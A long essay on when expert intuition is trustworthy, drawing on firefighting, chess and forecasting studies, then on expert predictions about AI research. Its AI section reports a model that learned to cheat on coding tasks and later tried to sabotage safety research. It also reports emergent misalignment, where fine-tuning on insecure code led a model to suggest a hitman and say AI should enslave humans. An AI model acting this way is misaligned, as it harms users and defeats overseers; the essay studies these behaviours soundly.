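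Denrell shows that even when people update their beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability, most end up too pessimistic, although their errors cancel out on average. He also cites research that uses this effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who distrusts strangers rarely deals with them, and so has few chances to correct the mistake. But spending less time on options that start badly is usually sensible, so people can't remove the bias without sometimes accepting more bad results.

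### Recognizing a wicked environment from the inside

Hogarth and colleagues explain how the settings can differ, but not how a person could tell which of the six cases applies. The typhoid doctor's experience in case E looked much like case A because his predictions kept coming true. In case D, the manager goes wrong because she doesn't know that the applicants have changed. People usually assume that the two settings match, which takes little effort and is often good enough because many judgments only need to be roughly right.

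An outsider can ask what happened to the people the manager rejected, whether her decisions affect the results, and whether today's applicants resemble earlier ones. The answers can reveal a mismatch even if no one has measured her accuracy. She could ask the same questions herself, but she has little reason to after a long run of apparent successes.

People who know that data are missing don't always know what to conclude. Hogarth and colleagues write that it is unclear how people should correct for missing observations, but Feiler (2015), in *Censored Feedback and Biased Perceptions of Risk, Capability, and Demand*, argues that censored feedback still contains enough information for an unbiased estimate. His claim holds for the shopkeeper. When she stocks 100 units, she sells out on about half of all days, so demand must be above 100 about half the time. If she also knows that demand is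 symmetrical, she can work out that its mean is 100, not 92. People seldom make this correction unaided, and Tong, Feiler and Larrick (2018), in *A Behavioral Remedy for the Censorship Bias*, developed a simple technique to help them.

The personnel manager is in a harder position, because she knows nothing about how the people she rejected would have performed. She can assume that the pattern she sees above a score of 10 continues below it, but she can't check this without hiring some people who failed the test.

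## What happens when an expert meets an unfamiliar case

An expert who meets an unfamiliar case may solve it anyway, or may fail to solve it but notice that something is unusual. Some experts do neither and still feel confident. Solving a new case, noticing that it is new, and knowing whether a hunch is sound are separate abilities, and an expert can have one without the others.

### The house that was too hot and too quiet

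In 1985, Klein's team interviewed a fire captain about a house fire he had fought about ten years earlier. The house was giving off smoke but showing no flames. He and his crew broke down the front door, took a hose through the living room and saw flames shooting up now and then in the next room. They sprayed the flames, but more kept appearing. The captain had left the ear flaps of his mask open, and he noticed that the room was unusually hot and quiet. "If you cool something down, it becomes cool and this didn't," he recalled. He ordered his men out.

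The fire was in the basement, directly below them, which explains why the water did nothing and how the house could be both hot and quiet. The captain hadn't suspected a basement fire and attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think his cue was the mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which go together in an ordinary house fire. Only three of the 127 decisions that the researchers classed as matching were of this kind.

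In the short version of the story, the floor collapsed within a minute after the crew left. In the longer version in the same document, the captain was still inside. He had sent one man outside to rest without telling the others, and when they shouted on their way out that the man was missing, he believed them and stayed behind. He was at the window asking about the man when the floor of the next room gave way, and he jumped out.

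The captain never worked out what was wrong, and he didn't have to, because leaving was the safe choice whatever the cause. Noticing a mismatch is less useful to a surgeon halfway through an operation, who can't walk away. We also can't learn from the story how often such feelings are right, because an officer is unlikely to tell an interviewer, ten years later, about the time he ordered everyone out and the floor held.

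### A week at the pumping station

At Christmas 1983, fire broke out at an oil pumping station with about 20 storage tanks. One tank ruptured and sent a wave of burning crude oil across a highway, where it engulfed a full 96,000-barrel tank. The flames eventually shrank to a ring around that tank's floating roof, but the officers feared the tank would burst too. None of them had seen a fire this large, and one captain noticed "blank stares" from even some of the most able men.

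It took little skill to see that this case was new. The officers had no familiar pattern to suggest what to do, so they decided slowly and in groups, and about 50 people drifted in and out of some of the meetings. Nine of the officers' 22 decisions took more than five minutes, while none of the 134 decisions in the other incidents took that long. In their table, Klein and colleagues class eight of the 22 as deliberating between options and four as constructing a new one, but in their text they write that the officers deliberated over roughly 59 percent.

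One captain did have relevant experience. Years earlier he had climbed a ladder beside a burning oil tank and put out a similar fire with foam. He and his colleagues considered doing the same here but decided it was too dangerous, since the tank might burst under whoever climbed it. They tried two other reasonable ways to apply foam, and both failed. First they sprayed it from a ladder truck on the highway, but the truck was too far away and the wind broke up the foam. The next day they used steel pipes that machine shops had made to hook over the side of the tank, but the heat destroyed the foam.

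The pipeline company then called in specialists from a related oil company. They boasted of their courage, ignored the chain of command and climbed the tank, but their truck froze and they too gave up. Two men from a different firm arrived at four the next morning. The local chiefs saw immediately that these two knew what to do and where to get the equipment. It took the two men several more days to put the fire out.

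A case that is unfamiliar to everyone present can therefore be routine for someone else. But the officers had trouble finding that person, because they couldn't judge skill at a task they had never done. The more boastful team turned out to be less competent, at least according to local officers who had come to dislike it.

### Good answers that hide better ones

At both fires, the officers could see that their method wasn't working. An expert gets no such warning when a familiar method works but a better one exists. Psychologists call the tendency to miss the better method the *Einstellung effect*, from the German for a mental set. In the 1940s the psychologist Abraham Luchins had people solve five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all by the same method. He then gave them a puzzle that needed a different, simpler method, and 64 percent failed it. Only 5 percent of a later group that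 had not practiced the first method failed.

An hour of practice with water jugs is too little to make someone an expert, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, tested strong chess players. They used a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was the "smothered mate", a famous five-move sequence that children learn in chess lessons. The other was less familiar and took only three moves. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. They also made a second, easier position by moving one bishop so that only the three-move mate worked. They gave it to the players who had missed the short mate and to a separate group of weaker players.

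| Players (number) | Average rating | Found the short mate with the familiar one available | Found it when it was the only mate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (6) | 2554 | 100% | Not tested |
| International masters (6) | 2443 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (11) | 2305 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters (11) | 2129 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (8) | 1895 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B (8) | 1677 | Not tested | 13% |
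| Class C (8) | 1506 | Not tested | 0% |

The masters did about as well with the familiar mate on the board as Class B players did without it. Class B players are rated roughly 600 points lower, and a player 600 points behind can normally expect to score about 3 percent. More skilled players were less affected by the familiar mate, which contradicts the popular idea that people become more rigid as they become more expert. The grandmasters' perfect record probably overstates their ability, because there were only six of them and the researchers' statistical model gives a typical grandmaster a 64 percent chance of finding the short mate.

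Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter one, but typically for only seven to ten seconds. Bilalić and colleagues point out that the players who found the shorter mate searched no longer than those who didn't, so effort doesn't explain who succeeded. It may still explain part of the overall effect. Candidate masters needed two minutes on average to find the short mate when it was the only one, but gave up after about eight seconds when they had already seen the smothered mate. Having a good answer may have hindered them more by cutting their search short than by keeping them from noticing the shorter mate.

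Eye-tracking evidence in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) suggests that a chess player's first idea draws the eyes toward information that fits it and away from information that doesn't, even while the player believes he or she is looking for alternatives. When the researchers told players that they had missed a three-move mate, one insisted that it must have been a different position, according to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*.

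Experts reject a familiar move if it turns out to be a blunder. They are most at risk of missing a better option when their first idea works well enough that nothing goes wrong. The recognition-primed decision model describes a person who takes the first workable option, so anyone who decides that way will sometimes overlook a better one. In a fire, where minutes count, the time saved is usually worth that risk.

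### Houses that burn differently

An unfamiliar case can also look familiar. A house fire in 2010 looked much like one in 1970 but often behaved very differently. Kerber measured the change for the safety-testing company UL in *Analysis of Changing Residential Fire Dynamics* (2012). He furnished three pairs of living rooms, with modern contents in one room of each pair and contents typical of the mid-twentieth century in the other, and lit each sofa with a candle. He then timed how long each room took to reach *flashover*, when almost everything in a room ignites.

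| Pair of rooms | Modern (min:sec) | Mid-century (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|
| Completely different furnishings | 3:40 | 29:30 |
| Only the sofa and chair differ | 4:45 | 34:15 |
| Larger rooms, different furnishings | 3:20 | Never |

The sofa and chair alone made a difference of nearly half an hour. Modern ones contain polyurethane foam instead of cotton, and foam releases its energy much faster. In an earlier experiment that Kerber describes, a foam chair and a cotton chair gave off almost the same total heat, but the foam chair's heat output peaked more than five times as high and in less than a third of the time.

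Floors have changed as well. With no ceiling underneath to protect them, a modern floor of engineered wood collapsed after 6 minutes in a test furnace, and a traditional floor after 18 minutes and 35 seconds. Kerber assumes that a fire crew arrives about eight minutes after a fire starts. If the floor begins to burn at flashover, a modern floor could collapse a minute and a half after the crew arrives, and a traditional one about 40 minutes after. These are worst cases, since a layer of gypsum board kept the modern floor standing for almost 27 minutes.

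The warning signs may have changed too. In a test described in FireRescue1's *Basement fires*, a floor of old lumber lasted 18 minutes and showed signs of burn-through two minutes before it fell. A floor of newly bought lumber failed after seven minutes with no such sign, even though its boards were deeper. The test included only one floor of each kind, so the evidence is limited. The captain with the "sixth sense" relied on other cues. Those might still be present in a modern house, but he would have had much less time to act on them.

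Some familiar signs now mean something else. Per Square Mile's *As furniture burns quicker, firefighters reconsider tactics* (2012) quotes Joseph Goldstein of the New York Times, who explained that a fire in a house full of plastics tends to use up the oxygen in a room before it runs out of fuel, so it looks as if it is dying. When firefighters cut a hole in the roof or break a window, as they had long done to release heat and smoke, fresh air rushes in and the fire flares up. A veteran who thinks a smoky, quiet room means the fire is nearly out is recognizing a real pattern, but one learned in houses that burned differently.

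Kerber tested rooms and building materials, not firefighters, so his experiments don't show how many officers misjudged modern fires. He reports that American firefighters spend less than 1 percent of their training on how fire behaves, so they learn most of it on the job. He also notes that the rate of traumatic deaths among firefighters inside buildings rose over three decades while the rate outside fell, which fits his explanation but doesn't establish it.

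The change also varies by country. Southwest Research Institute (2020) burned rooms furnished to American, French and British standards. The American and French rooms reached flashover in five to six minutes. The British room took 22 minutes, probably because its upholstery contained the most flame retardant. An officer with sound intuitions about British living rooms might react dangerously slowly in an American one.

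### What fire services have changed

In July 2012 the New York City Fire Department, UL and the US standards institute NIST set fire to vacant row houses on Governors Island to compare tactics. Kerber told reporters that spraying water through a window or door before opening up the building seemed to work faster than the conventional order, according to DNAinfo's *FDNY Conducts Live Burn Firefighting Experiments on Governors Island* (2012). The fire commissioner, Salvatore Cassano, said in FSRI's *Governors Island Experiments* that his department had already seen fires burning faster and hotter, and wanted the tests partly to "validate what we've informally observed". New York's firefighters had therefore noticed the change on their own, but they needed the experiments to work out how to respond to it.

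The results contradicted some beliefs that experienced officers had been certain of. The officer in the 1985 interviews who never considered fighting a house fire from outside believed that the water would drive the fire deeper into the building. He complained that people who should have known better often fought fires from outside. FireRescue1, a trade publication, now lists the belief that hose streams push fire as a myth, based on more than ten years of data from NIST and UL. Going inside may still have been right for that house. But an officer who always sends the crew inside doesn't see what happens when water comes from outside, so even 20 years of putting out fires successfully might never have corrected his belief.

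NIST describes an online course that gives advice on controlling air flow and attacking from outside, based on the Governors Island results. In 2020 the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) published NFPA 1700, its first guide to connect research on fire behavior with firefighting tactics, according to UL's fire research institute, FSRI (2020). NFPA Journal (2021) reports that the guide summarizes more than 30 studies and that fire officers from many departments advised the researchers. The guide includes the *transitional attack*, in which a crew sprays water from outside to improve conditions before going in. NFPA Journal counts this as an offensive tactic rather than a retreat.

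The guide itself needs regular revision. In the podcast episode *NFPA 1700 Connecting the Work*, committee members discussed its 2026 update with Vance. One addition concerns lithium-ion battery fires, which few veterans would have seen early in their careers.

Trainers have also become warier of experience itself. American wildland firefighters like to describe recognition as a "slide tray" of remembered fires, and many conclude that a good firefighter has a lot of slides. *Slide Tray vs Critical Thinking* (2019), a training text from the National Wildfire Coordinating Group, warns that slides can also lead people into shortcuts.

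### Skill in some tasks and not in others

Kahneman and Klein use the term *fractionated expertise* for real skill in some of a profession's tasks and none in others. Nurses, physicians and auditors showed this pattern in Shanteau's review, and Kahneman and Klein think it is the norm in professional life. They name chess as one of the few activities in which a master never meets a truly new kind of challenge.

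Klein was thinking of people who do the same task for years and then meet an unusual case, such as firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel supports have lost their heat shielding. Kahneman was thinking of people who take knowledge that serves one purpose and use it for another, as when an analyst who can judge a company's products also judges its share price. In Klein's examples, something may look odd and put the expert on guard. But the analyst sees nothing odd about the share price and does know a great deal about the company.

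According to Kahneman and Klein, both professionals and the people watching them have difficulty telling where the professionals' skill ends. The dentist who replaced two of the banker's fillings was presumably good at fillings, but the banker had trigeminal neuralgia, a nerve disorder that fillings don't treat.

### Where hunches come from when there is no skill

An expert who has no relevant experience doesn't usually draw a blank. Something still comes to mind, and it feels like any other intuition.

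It may be the answer to an easier question, as when people asked to predict Julie's college grades report how impressive her early reading was. Statistics gives a better method. If a person is *z* standard deviations above average on one measure, the best linear prediction for another measure is

predicted position = *r* × *z*

where *r* is the correlation between the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Julie's early reading was 2 standard deviations above average and that *r* is 0.2. Her grades should then be about 0.4 standard deviations above average. If the average grade is 3.1 and the standard deviation is 0.4, the best guess is 3.26. Someone who matches her grades to her reading will guess 3.9.

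A hunch can also start from whatever number a person happened to hear first, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. Suppose researchers ask one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and ask another group the same question about $30,000. Both groups then estimate the average price. Kahneman and Klein would expect the two groups' estimates to differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the anchors. The high number brings Mercedes and BMWs to mind, and the low one brings Volkswagens. People then average over a biased sample of cars, and confidently deny that the first number affected them. Researchers have also found large anchoring effects in courtrooms and property sales.

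Many such errors would be easy to catch. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. About half of the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got this wrong, as did about 90 percent at some less selective universities. They knew enough arithmetic to check their first answer, but nothing about it prompted them to.

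### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein argue that a person's confidence often depends on how well the available information hangs together, and not on how good it is. Suppose that three witnesses each have a 70 percent chance of correctly saying whether an aircraft is military or civilian, and that both kinds are equally common. If all three independently say that it is military, the chance that they are right is

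0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.93

If two of them are repeating what the first one said, the chance is still 0.70. The listener hears the same consistent story in both cases and will probably feel just as sure. Aboard the *Vincennes*, the "F-14" label spread from a single misread signal, and later reports agreed with it.

This also explains why an expert can be good at noticing strange cases but bad at judging his own hunches. The captain in the hot, quiet house compared the fire with hundreds of others. To judge a hunch the same way, he would have to know what had produced it, and Kahneman and Klein think that even experts have little ability to see this in themselves. They add that non-experts certainly don't know when they don't know, even if true experts do, as is sometimes said. A person with fractionated expertise can be an expert and a non-expert on the same day, depending on the task.

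Klein is nevertheless more optimistic about the people he has studied. He finds that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually refuse to judge matters outside their area. A structural engineer, for example, will send a client to another engineer who knows the material better. Klein suggests that people learn their limits in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, especially when they are personally at risk.

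One way to test this is to measure *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of judgments that prove right. If a well-calibrated doctor gives each of 100 diagnoses a 90 percent chance, about 90 will be correct. Weather forecasters are very well calibrated. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when American forecasters gave a 30 percent chance of rain, it rained about 30 percent of the time. Physicians have done much worse on at least one common problem. Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead reported in 1981 that physicians greatly overestimated the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia, and that most of the patients they thought very likely to have it did not.

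Feedback explains this difference better than the stakes do. A forecaster states a probability of rain every day and soon finds out whether it rained, while a doctor rarely states a probability and doesn't X-ray every patient who coughs. Some of the doctors may also have leaned toward the more dangerous diagnosis out of caution. The stakes can't account for the difference, because a missed case of pneumonia can kill and a wrong rain forecast seldom does. On this evidence, Klein is right that clear feedback matters, but serious consequences don't seem to be enough.

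These studies also don't test Klein's claim that experts recognize when a question lies outside their everyday work. They measure calibration on that work, and a forecaster who is perfectly calibrated about rain can still be overconfident about hail. Klein bases his view on having watched many professionals decline questions outside their usual work, but he and Kahneman cite no measurements of how often this happens.

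Chess should be a favorable setting for expert intuition, since players get prompt, clear feedback and lose games when they are wrong. Bilalić and colleagues showed both mates to 12 other strong players (average rating 2231) and asked them to predict how many people would find the shorter one. They predicted that 86 percent of international masters, 74 percent of masters and 59 percent of candidate masters would find it. The actual figures were 50, 18 and 0 percent. One of the 12 told the researchers to find a harder problem because no master would miss the solution. However, these players were judging their peers rather than themselves, and they had already seen the answer, which makes any problem look easier.

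Personal risk doesn't reliably produce caution either. The chief and his superior in the old mansion were 95 percent sure that the fire was out while they were standing on the second floor with only one stairway down.

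## How well experts predict new results about AI

AI researchers regularly meet new cases, because each generation of models can behave in ways the last one didn't. Occasionally someone asks them, or other experts, to commit to a prediction before seeing a result. Comparing these predictions with the results gives the most direct evidence of how good expert intuitions about AI are, though only a few of the comparisons concern alignment.

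### A result that surprised alignment researchers

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from early 2025. The researchers *fine-tuned* (further trained) GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on 6,000 coding exercises in which a user asks for ordinary code and the reply contains a security flaw that it doesn't mention. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80 percent of the time. But its answers on subjects unrelated to code also changed. It told a bored user to look for expired medicines to take, suggested a hitman to someone tired of her husband, and said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The team called this broader change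 *emergent misalignment*.

The effect depended on details that would have been hard to guess. Training on secure code didn't produce it. Training on the same insecure code didn't either when the user had asked for the flaws, for example to teach a class, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to matter. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models but rose to about 50 percent in the newer GPT-4.1. Someone who had tried the experiment only on weaker models would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion.

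Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. Owain Evans, who supervised the project, describes this "little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. The team doesn't appear to have published the number of respondents or their ratings.

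This survey comes as close as any measurement described here to testing intuitions about alignment, but it is a weak test. The team ran it because they already had a strange result. Alignment researchers who could correctly predict 19 results out of 20 would look like poor forecasters if they were surveyed only about the twentieth. The survey shows that they can be badly surprised, but not how often.

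Respondents did at least answer before they knew the result. Some people found it unremarkable afterwards. One online critic argued that models generalize misalignment just as they generalize any other concept, and that "emergent sportiness" would deserve as much attention. That explanation may be right, but Evans knows of no theory or argument that predicted the effect in advance. People who already know an answer tend to overestimate how easy it was to find. The chess players who had been shown the shorter mate made this mistake.

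The same critic also thought the effect was weaker than it looked. The 20 percent figure came from questions the team had selected. On questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 5.7 percent of the time, about as often as a version trained to comply with harmful requests (5.2 percent). This is a fair objection to the 20 percent figure, and if the effect is that small, the researchers who didn't expect it were less wrong than they seemed.

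Later experiments produced stronger effects. Betley and colleagues cite one in which models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, though the critic replied that bad advice is much closer to the test questions than bad code is. Evans told 80,000 Hours about a more realistic experiment at the AI company Anthropic, in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during training that resembled the company's own and then tried to sabotage safety research. The effect seems real, but its size depends heavily on the training data and the test questions.

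### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues tested experts on 45 questions with known answers. Each question described two methods from a conference paper and asked which had performed better on a set of standard tests, or benchmarks. The 25 experts were divided evenly among five topics, including alignment. About two-thirds had published on their topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each question.

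The majority vote of the five experts was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 percent), no better than flipping a coin. With so few pairs, the 95 percent interval runs from about 35 to 63 percent, so the experts may have had a little skill. Wen and colleagues also took the most accurate expert on each topic, and these five scored 60 percent. But they picked these experts by their scores on the same pairs. If five people guess at random on nine pairs, the highest score will average about 69 percent, so 60 percent is not evidence of skill.

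The experts agreed with one another somewhat more than chance would predict. An individual's answer matched the majority 75 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent if five people were flipping coins. The experts apparently shared some ideas about what makes a method good, but those ideas didn't help them identify the better methods. One such idea may have been that sophisticated mathematics is a good sign, since the experts often chose complicated methods that had done worse.

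Wen and colleagues also built an AI system by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and letting it search older papers. It got 64.4 percent of the experts' pairs right, only seven more than the experts did, but it also scored 77 percent on the full set of 1,585 pairs, which the experts didn't attempt. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 percent.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, obtained a similar result with a much smaller model. After they fine-tuned it on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, it chose correctly in 77.1 percent of new pairs, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5, which had no such training. A model had to choose correctly in both orders of a pair to score, so random guessing would earn only about 25 percent. Another version of the small model scored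 67.5 percent on the pairs Wen's team had collected. It often justified its choices badly, for example by calling one idea "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates. Mule and colleagues report no comparison with human experts.

The success of these systems on new pairs shows that the descriptions contain valid cues, so the outcomes were predictable. The experts probably failed because they had too little practice. A researcher may spend months on a project before learning whether one idea works, and seldom hears about ideas that other people tried and abandoned. The fine-tuned systems were trained on thousands of pairs, each with a recorded winner.

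This study is only moderately close to alignment. Even for the pairs on that topic, the task was to predict which method would score higher on benchmarks, and a model can score well without being aligned.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Experts have also predicted what people can do with AI's help. In a 2025 trial by the nonprofit Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The organizers supplied the materials but few instructions. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use several AI models. The main measure was how many novices completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

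In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including 30 biosecurity experts, to forecast the results. The table gives the median forecasts.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (77) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

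The success rates correspond to about five people without AI and four with it, so the trial can't show whether AI helped slightly, hindered slightly or made no difference. But chance can hardly explain the gap between 5.2 percent and the median forecast of 27 percent. Most forecasters expected the novices to do better than they did and AI to help them much more than it did.

Virologists know the most about this kind of work, yet their median forecasts were the furthest off, possibly because the beginners they see usually have a supervisor, while these novices had none. The comparison between groups is noisy, however. Even the clearest difference, between the virologists and everyone else in forecasts for the AI condition, was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the superforecasters came closest and the virologists came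 last in more than 75 percent of the samples. These results suggest that knowing virology didn't help much, but they don't establish that it made the forecasts worse.

The trial concerns misuse of AI rather than alignment, and it tested models from mid-2025. The forecasters also had only one result to predict, so a person could do well or badly by luck. Luck matters less in general forecasting tournaments, which score people on many questions.

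### Developers' sense of their own speed

People can also misjudge AI after watching it work for many hours. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or prohibit the use of AI.

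| | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers' forecasts of how long particular tasks would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. They were quite good at telling long tasks from short ones but wrong about whether AI made them faster, which is a clear case of fractionated expertise.

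A developer who finishes a task gets feedback on how long it took, but not on how long it would have taken without AI. Similarly, a personnel manager doesn't find out how well the applicants she rejects would have done the job. Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They may have noticed the time they saved more than the time they lost, though the recordings can't confirm this.

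The trial is not about alignment, and its main result is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time when they could use AI, and 47 new ones took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger.

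Developers could not tell from feeling faster with AI whether they actually were, since those who felt faster were mostly wrong in early 2025 but probably right a year later.

Technical workers' estimates of how much they gain from AI are still doubtful. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the *value* of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR's own staff estimated the smallest increase in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

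### AI systems that choose experiments

*Research taste* is skill at judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are known. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared the taste of AI models and human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The models and experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same for all of them, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

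Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two on each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. They then calculated a *compute multiplier*:

multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a score / computing time the model needed to reach it

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so any comparison between people and AI on these tasks will soon be outdated.

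This is strong evidence that AI can choose experiments well when it can see how they turn out. The model or expert saw a score after each experiment and could use it to plan the next one, so the test measures learning from feedback as well as good first guesses. Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of always guessing that the next score would equal the last and the best that random variation allows. Human experts didn't take this second test.

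The problems in TasteVal were deliberately easy to score. Jaffe and Sherburn also made harder versions of four of them, hiding the scoring method and the scores so that models had to devise their own measures of progress. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to about 0.06. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts didn't attempt the harder versions, so their efficiency might have fallen just as much.

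People still seemed better at judging whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people who made the strongest attempts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. This weakness could matter more for alignment evidence, where researchers may have only a few odd observations and no score to check their interpretation against.

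### Judging safety research without a score

The fine-tuned systems learned from thousands of pairs with recorded winners, and the models in TasteVal received a score after each experiment. Many judgments about alignment get neither kind of feedback. For example, nobody can quickly find out whether a research proposal would make future AI systems safer, and few proposals are similar enough for the result of one to help much in predicting the result of another.

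Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, measured whether safety researchers agree with one another. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field rated 135 proposals written by an AI model. At first, their preferences between two proposals matched other researchers' only 53 percent of the time.

Such low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that they had no skill. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers each pick it with probability *p*, making independent errors. The chance that they agree is

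*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 53 percent would then correspond to an accuracy of 62 percent. But 53 percent is close enough to 50 that the experts may all have been guessing. Even high agreement wouldn't show that they were accurate.

The researchers then discussed their ratings in pairs and revised them. Their overall agreement with researchers outside the discussion didn't improve. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion, where it reached 68 percent. Strong confidence may therefore be a sign that other researchers would agree, though this figure comes from just 65 comparisons.

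Baig and colleagues built their final test from confident judgments in which a researcher had rated one proposal much higher than the other. They estimate that experts would match these preferences 77 percent of the time. The best AI model they tried, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched them 60 percent of the time, and the others did no better than chance. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the researchers could talk before answering and the models couldn't. A larger problem is that the test measures agreement with the researchers' preferences, which may have been wrong.

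An informal experiment from 2026 has a similar limitation. Its organizers took four alignment papers, hid everything but the main finding, and asked seven AI models to propose the missing experiments. With up to 64 proposals per attempt, the models together found all eight hidden experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another, by some of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment. A model got credit for proposing the right experiment even if it predicted the opposite result. The exercise therefore tested whether models could guess which experiments the researchers had run, not whether they could predict the results.

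Some alignment questions can be answered quickly. A few experiments were enough to show that training on insecure code could make GPT-4o misaligned, and researchers could have estimated the probability of that result beforehand. The survey that came closest to collecting such estimates has no published scores.

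## Whether anyone can have valid intuitions about new alignment evidence

AI researchers sometimes have to react to behavior that nobody has seen in a model before. A skeptic can argue from Kahneman and Klein's conditions that no one's intuition about it deserves trust:

1. A person's intuition about a kind of case deserves trust only if such cases offer stable cues and the person has learned those cues from cases with known outcomes.
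2. When a kind of alignment evidence is new, nobody has seen cases of it with known outcomes.
3. Therefore nobody's intuition about that kind of evidence deserves trust.

The conclusion follows, but an untrained hunch could still be right by luck, and slow analysis could still find the right answer. The evidence itself may also be informative, since valid cues can exist before anyone has learned them. The second premise is the most open to dispute, because its truth depends on what counts as the same kind of case and on what a person is trying to judge.

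### What researchers are trying to judge

When a model deceives someone during a test, researchers may want to know what a follow-up experiment will show, why the model did it, or whether a more capable model will be safe to release. Their experience prepares them much better for some of these judgments than for others.

| Judgment | Learning setting | Target setting | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
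| What an experiment will show | Earlier experiments, mostly published ones | The next experiment, often on a newer model | Clear and fairly quick |
| Why a model acted as it did | Earlier cases, many with no confirmed explanation | One new case | Partial, from further experiments |
| Whether a stronger model will be safe | Weaker models, in tests and in use | A stronger model in use | Slow and incomplete |

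The skeptical argument is weakest for experimental results. At least some results are predictable, as the fine-tuned AI systems showed, and anyone who writes down a forecast will soon learn whether it was right. Experience can still mislead researchers when models change, as it would have misled someone who had trained only weaker models on insecure code.

Explanations are harder to learn from because they are harder to check. In the fire captain's case, the fire under the living room was a physical fact that other people could confirm afterwards. A researcher who thinks that a model lied in order to finish its task can read the model's written reasoning and examine its internal activity, but both also need interpretation. Someone could explain a hundred such cases and become more confident without ever learning which explanations were correct.

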